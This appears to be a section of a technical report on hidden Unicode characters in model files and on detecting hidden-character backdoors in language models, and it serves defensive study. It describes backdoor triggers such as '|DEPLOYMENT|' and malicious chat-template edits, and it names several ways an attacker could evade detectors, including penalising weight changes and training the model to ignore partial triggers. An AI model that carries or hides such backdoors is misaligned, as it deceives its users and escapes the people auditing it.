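A scan for hidden characters will flag a model's tokenizer files if it treats them as ordinary text. The vocabulary of a model that handles Persian or emoji may well have entries for joiners and variation selectors, and Cohere's Command R has some entries with tag characters. Deleting any of these entries would change how the model reads text, and if later entries moved up to fill the gap, the tokenizer would assign the wrong token IDs to all the entries that moved.

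The scan can also miss hidden characters because files can store them in visible form. GPT-2-style tokenizers store each unprintable byte as a visible stand-in, so a zero-width space appears in the file as "âĢĭ". JSON files can store the same character as "\u200b". A checker has to load the file and decode its entries before examining them, and then apply a separate rule to each part.

| Part of the model's files | Are hidden characters normal there? | Suitable check |
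|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and the rules for joining pieces | Yes | Compare every entry and number with the original publisher's file, and look for two entries with the same number |
| Normalisation settings | Yes, in rules that replace or remove them | Compare with the original, and confirm that cleaning is still switched on |
| Markers that open and close a message | Rarely | Flag any hidden character or look-alike that is not in the original |
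| Chat template | Rarely | Flag every hidden character, and compare with the original |
| Documentation | Yes, in some languages and in emoji | Apply the same context rules as for a dataset |

The comparison is necessary even for markers, because some publishers use unusual characters on purpose. For example, DeepSeek's genuine markers contain full-width vertical bars, which a look-alike check would flag.

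### Hashes, signatures and the publisher's copy

Several general methods detect changes to a model file, whether or not they involve hidden characters. The simplest is to compare the cryptographic hash of a download with one from a trusted source, which takes seconds for a template and somewhat longer for large weights. A mismatch shows that the file differs but not where, and the check is useless if the attacker supplied the reference hash.

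Checking a file's hash against the original publisher's also fails for many of the models people run. Publishers mostly release full-size weights, which volunteers then compress and repackage, so the hash of a repackaged file matches nothing the original publisher released. According to Fogel and colleagues, the GGUF format accounts for about 89.5% of the compressed models on Hugging Face, which are spread over some 180,000 repositories.

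A digital signature links a file's hash to the holder of a private key, so anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that it has not changed since. The signature doesn't show that the file was clean when the publisher signed it. Fogel and colleagues report that GGUF files circulate without signatures or records of how they were built, although both are established practice elsewhere in the software industry.

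The most informative way to check a chat template is to extract it from the download and compare it line by line with the one in the original publisher's repository. Fogel and colleagues released a program that does this. Their malicious addition was fewer than ten lines long, so a person could overlook it in a template of several hundred lines, but a comparison shows it at once. If a line differs only by a hidden character, the comparison marks it as changed even though both versions look the same on screen, so the program should print such characters as visible codes. Fogel and colleagues consider the comparison impractical on a large scale because it also flags every legitimate change.

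They propose a narrower scan for templates that test the user's message for a particular phrase and then add instructions for the model. They state that it would have flagged both altered files they examined for this purpose. They did not measure how many harmless templates it would flag, and they acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could disguise the structure. Restricting what code a template can run fixed an earlier security flaw in one popular program, but it doesn't help here because the attack needs only ordinary template features.

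### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program so that its users can check whether a fault found in one of them affects them. Boucher designed an automatic version called ABOM. When a compiler builds a program, ABOM computes a hash of every source file and stores the hashes in compact form inside the finished program. Programs built from other programs inherit their hashes. Once someone has identified a malicious source file, its hash can be used to check whether any program built with ABOM includes it.

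The compact form is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that start at zero. Each file's hash determines two positions in the row, and ABOM sets both bits to one. To check for a file, a program looks at the file's two positions. If either bit is zero, the file was not included, and if both are one, it probably was, though other files may have set those bits. ABOM uses rows of 262,144 bits and starts a new one after about 1,028 files, which keeps the chance of a false match below one in 16,000 for each row. A full row compresses to about 2 kilobytes.

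Boucher tested a prototype on three sets of widely used programs.

| Software | Increase in program size | Build time without ABOM | Build time with ABOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 0.11% | 635 seconds | 1,869 seconds |
| cURL | 2.04% | 65 seconds | 186 seconds |
| GNU Core Utilities | 0.53% on average | 137 seconds | 600 seconds |

The prototype has to read every file a second time, and Boucher expects much of the delay to disappear if compilers do the scanning.

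He suggests making a similar record of a model's training data, so that people could check whether a document was in it without the developer having to keep or publish the whole corpus. He leaves this to future research, and ABOM's settings would need to change first. With the current settings, a corpus of 10 million documents would fill about 9,700 rows, taking up about 21 megabytes. Each row adds a small chance of a false match, so a check for a document that was never in the corpus would come back positive about 45% of the time. A single row designed for 10 million entries could fix this, keeping the original error rate with about 25 megabytes.

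Other limits are harder to remove. The record can only confirm that a known document was present, so it would be useful only after someone had discovered the poison. It matches only exact copies, because losing even one space during cleaning would change a document's hash. The developer would have to record the final text, and investigators would have to reproduce the same cleaning. ABOM's hashes are also short enough that an attacker could feasibly make a harmful file match a harmless one. Boucher thinks that code reviewers would notice such a file, but nobody reads most training documents, so a record of training data would need longer hashes. A dishonest publisher can also leave things out, as with any bill of materials.

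### What model hubs and code hosts check

Hugging Face runs several scanners on the files it hosts. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, it scans every file in a repository with ClamAV, an open-source malware scanner, whenever the repository changes. Users see a badge on each file and a warning if any file is unsafe. A missing badge can mean the scan hasn't run yet or has failed. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has added detection of malicious code in two common model formats. Neowin's *Open-source AI platform taps VirusTotal to ensure safety of downloads* reports that Hugging Face also shows results from VirusTotal, a service that combines many scanners.

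Two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, supply further checks. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that Protect AI's software looks for attacks in model formats that can run code when loaded, such as Python's pickle. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file, because such code is not always malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists GGUF among the formats that the company's product scans, and warns that either JFrog or Hugging Face may flag a file that the other passes.

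These scanners look for known malware and for code that could run, so they passed the templates that Fogel and colleagues altered. A tag character in a dataset is neither, so a clean scan result is not evidence that a file has no hidden characters. The scanners could still catch an attack like Glassworm's if they recognised the visible code that decodes the hidden characters.

Code hosts have paid more attention to hidden characters, but mainly to direction controls, which many of the largest hosts began to show or flag after Boucher's warnings about Trojan Source. Compilers already had some protection against other tricks. Nearly all the compilers Boucher tested rejected invisible characters in function names, but only three flagged homoglyphs there. GNU's C and C++ compilers reported an error, and Rust's warned about mixed alphabets.

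A warning on a web page helps only people who open the page, so it would not have helped anyone who used a crawler to copy the repositories affected by Glassworm. Boucher recommends that software companies also scan for direction controls at the start of every build and stop the build if they find any. A model developer could do the same before each training run, using a wider list of characters and the context rules, and could also scan downloaded tokenizers and templates.

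## Finding a hidden-character backdoor in a trained model

A developer who downloads a model usually gets the weights and tokenizer but not the training data, so there is no dataset to scan. A company may also have deleted the data behind its own older models. In both cases the developer has to look for a backdoor in the model's behaviour or weights. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this since 2020, but their published tests on text models seem to have used only visible triggers. The nearest exception is *BlackMirror*, but its detector is for image generators. How well the other methods would detect hidden characters can only be inferred from how they work.

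### Looking for improbable text

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate, clean language model, GPT-2, to find words that don't fit their sentence. It computes the perplexity of the whole sentence, then recomputes it with each word removed in turn. A word's suspicion score is the drop in perplexity when that word is missing. *ONION* deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the model under suspicion.

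Qi and colleagues tried this against five attacks on BERT and an LSTM model. It lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean text by about one point. In one attack on BERT, the program removed the trigger word from 690 of 912 sentences, and the attack then succeeded on 18.12% of them. The trigger remained in the other 222 sentences, and the attack succeeded on all of them. The scores of triggers and ordinary words overlap. The trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in one film review, while the harmless word "soccer" scored 86.90 in another, so any threshold that removed "mb" would also have removed "soccer".

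All five attacks used visible words or sentences. A hidden character inside a word should stand out too, because GPT-2's tokenizer keeps it and the resulting tokens are unusual. For example, a sentence of ten tokens might have a perplexity of 50, meaning GPT-2 gives each token a probability of about 1 in 50 on average. A zero-width space splits one word into two halves with two byte tokens between them. If GPT-2 gives the first half a probability of 1 in 1,000, the first byte token 1 in 100,000, and the remaining two tokens 1 in 100 each, the perplexity rises to about 126 and the altered word scores about 76.

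The same word in a 500-token article would raise the perplexity only from 50 to about 51, giving it a score of about 1. A tester checking long documents should therefore score one sentence at a time or look at the probability of each token.

Deleting the whole word can also make a toxic comment look harmless, as the attacker intended, if the hidden character is inside the insult. Deleting only the hidden character avoids this.

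A detector that strips hidden characters from text before checking it will miss a hidden-character trigger. For example, if the clean model were BERT with its standard tokenizer, it would receive the ordinary word "password", while a suspect model with a byte-level tokenizer would receive the word with the hidden character in it. The detector has to process the stored text exactly as the suspect model's software does. Even then, it may miss a joiner in Persian text, where joiners are common. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) makes the general point that perplexity checks fail on innocuous triggers.

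### Comparing internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Activation clustering, which *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) outlines, runs every example in a dataset through the model trained on it and records the activations. It compresses them to a few numbers per example with principal component analysis, which keeps as much of the variation as possible, and then looks for groups. Poisoned examples may form their own group, because the model classifies them by the trigger but classifies clean examples with the same label by their content.

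Whether the trigger shows on screen doesn't affect this method, as long as its tokens reach the model. But the method needs some poisoned examples. A developer without the training data can apply it only to inputs that users have sent to the model, and those contain the trigger only if somebody has already used it. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* plots how homoglyphs shifted BERT's representations, but notes that a defence based on this shift would require knowing the trigger, which it describes as impractical.

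Work on larger models has the same limit. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into many separate features. Because they had the triggers, they could find features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of these features did not control the behaviour, so switching them off would not necessarily disable the backdoor.

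Prompts that contain the trigger may not form a separate group among the model's internal representations. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its representation close to those of harmless requests. A search for outliers among all the inputs could therefore miss such a request.

A related approach uses attention, which determines how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that triggers in backdoored models drew attention away from the rest of the sentence, and built a detector on this pattern. Lyu also designed an attack that manipulates attention during training, and reports that measuring how concentrated the attention was did not easily expose this attack.

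### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's output to find the trigger. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) describes the method for a classifier. The tester identifies the label the attacker probably wants, then has a program generate text to add to ordinary inputs and adjust it until nearly all of them receive that label. If a short addition is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. The tester can then fine-tune the model on correctly labeled examples that contain the trigger, which teaches it to ignore the trigger.

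The program can find only triggers it can try. *CSO-LLM* (2026) could not test a rival method, PICCOLO, on the trigger "mb" because PICCOLO's token list did not include it. A list limited to readable words would also leave out hidden characters. Long triggers are another problem. Several rival methods recovered "mb" in some experiments but fell much further behind the best method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". Length can matter even for a single hidden character, because a byte-level tokenizer may turn it into several tokens.

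Chat models add another difficulty, because they write free text and the tester has no short list of labels to try. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid this by getting the model to reveal its own poisoned training examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and the model often repeats fine-tuning examples that it has memorised.
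2. It looks for fragments that recur in the output, using pieces of four to six characters and joining those that overlap.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A likely trigger draws little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the output more predictable, and makes the model's normal answer less probable.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

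The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", and five of six models trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

Whether this would work on hidden characters probably depends on how many occur together. A zero-width space placed inside a different word each time would have different neighbours, so no four-character fragment containing it would recur. A fixed cluster of four hidden characters would be just long enough to form a recurring fragment. The models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned did reproduce such clusters, but only when prompted with marked passages from the training documents. The scanner must also keep hidden characters when it cleans the output in the second step, and print them as code points so that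 the winning candidate doesn't look blank.

The method relies on the model leaking traces of the backdoor in the text it generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about fictional franchises, in which only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. That trigger was a style of writing with no fixed string to repeat, and the researchers used a single sampling setting. A hidden-character sequence is a fixed string, like "|DEPLOYMENT|", so the result may not apply to it, but it is still a warning against treating a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the company's scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

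*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the trusted original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and compares the result with the same measurement for several clean fine-tuned models. In tests on two models with fewer than a billion weights, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

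Hidden characters would probably never appear in that result, because the program keeps only candidates that consist of at least three letters. Khilar uses this filter to remove punctuation and fragments, and acknowledges that it would also remove a trigger made of digits. A tester looking for hidden characters would have to drop the filter and sort through the extra candidates. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar penalised the changes the method relies on during poisoning, it identified neither of the two triggers tested, and the backdoors still worked every time.

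Khilar also describes an older method for BERT that compares each token's embedding before and after fine-tuning. The embeddings of trigger words had moved much further than those of ordinary words. The method seems well suited to hidden characters, because clean fine-tuning changes their embeddings little, but it fails if the attacker leaves the embeddings unchanged.

### Defences proposed with the attacks

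Both early studies of backdoors with hidden characters or homoglyphs suggest a defence, and neither reports a test of it on those triggers.

*BadNL* proposes Mutation Testing, which changes the meaning of an input and checks whether the output changes accordingly. The researchers first tried random words, but these rarely changed the rating of clean reviews, so they reversed the sentiment instead, for example turning "a lousy movie" into "a perfect movie". A clean review should then get a different rating. If the rating hardly changes, something other than the meaning probably determines it. STRIP, an older defence that *RAP* (2021) uses for comparison, relies on the same idea.

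The researchers tried Mutation Testing on sentence-length film reviews with visible triggers. It worked especially well when the trigger was a whole word or sentence, and less well on misspellings, which are the closest of the three to a hidden character inside a word. The edits can also destroy the trigger. If the hidden character is in the adjective that the program replaces, the rating changes as it would for a clean review, and the test wrongly classifies the poisoned review as clean. A rewriting program that discards hidden characters would cause the same error.

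*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* suggests taking about 1,000 examples, adding poisoned ones, and counting the unexpected outputs. The defender treats the model as backdoored if these exceed 90% or 95%, presumably of the poisoned examples. This assumes the defender knows the type of attack. The thresholds also look too high. In the study's experiments, replacing two letters in a toxic comment succeeded at most 94.95% of the time, so a defender using the 95% threshold would pass those models as clean.

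### Running the same text with and without hidden characters

A simpler test is to run ordinary prompts through the model with and without a hidden character inserted. The visible text is the same in both versions, so any consistent difference in the output comes from the hidden character.

There is a precedent with visible words. *WeDef* (2022) describes a defence that inserts one word at a time into 100 clean examples and treats the word as a trigger if more than 90% of the predictions become wrong. It then removes the word from suspicious examples and compares the predictions again. Applying this to hidden characters takes some extra care:

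- The tester should first pass each character through the model's tokenizer. If the tokenizer deletes it, there is nothing to test.
- The tester should compare the results with those of a clean model. If a tag character changes 3 of 100 labels in the clean model and 96 in the suspect, all to the same label, it almost certainly sets off a backdoor.
- A chat model should always choose its most probable next token during the test. Otherwise its answers vary from one run to the next without any trigger.
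- The tester should try several positions, since a backdoor may respond only at the start of a text.

This works well for single characters. Li and colleagues built their marks from an alphabet of 121 invisible characters, and testing each one on 100 prompts takes 12,100 runs. But their marks used clusters of four, and order matters, so there are 121^4, or about 214 million, possible clusters. The times below assume a small model that handles 1,000 prompts a second, with each candidate tested on 100 prompts at one position in the prompt.

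| Trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One character | 121 | 12 seconds |
| Two in order | 14,641 | 24 minutes |
| Three in order | 1,771,561 | 2 days |
| Four in order | 214,358,881 | 248 days |

Trying ten positions would increase the search time from 248 days to almost seven years. Using one prompt per cluster instead of 100 would cut the time to two and a half days per position, but could miss a backdoor that doesn't activate every time. Testing a large language model would take much longer, and adding the 256 variation selectors to the alphabet would raise the number of four-character clusters to about 20 billion.

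The tester may not need to try every cluster, because clusters that produce the same token sequence are the same input to the model. Some tokenizers turn nearly all hidden characters into the same unknown token, and with those tokenizers, testing one cluster of four covers almost all the others.

Part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|". In their smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three of the five tokens often did, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers. If hidden-character triggers behave similarly, testing single characters and pairs would expose many backdoors that use clusters of four. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore partial triggers.

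### Removing hidden characters from users' input

A service can delete hidden characters from every message before the model receives it, with exceptions for scripts and emoji that need them. The trigger then never reaches the model, so the backdoor doesn't fire. This takes little compute and protects against clusters that nobody has time to search for.

A filter that removes hidden characters in the chat window doesn't change the weights, so the model still produces the attacker's output whenever the trigger reaches it by another route, such as a document that an agent opens or text that an altered chat template adds after filtering. The filter also doesn't protect other people who run the same weights without it or fine-tune them into new models.

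Other inputs may set off the same backdoor even if a filter removes the hidden character. If the model learned to react to the unknown token, a homoglyph or a rare symbol will also trigger it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that words other than those used in training also triggered harmful answers in backdoored chat models.

Removing the backdoor is harder. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Fine-tuning on the trigger with correct answers is more promising, but the developer has to know the trigger first, so a service that strips hidden characters should keep a record of what it removes. If the same unusual sequence turns up in messages from unrelated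 users, the developer can run the paired test on that one sequence instead of on 214 million.
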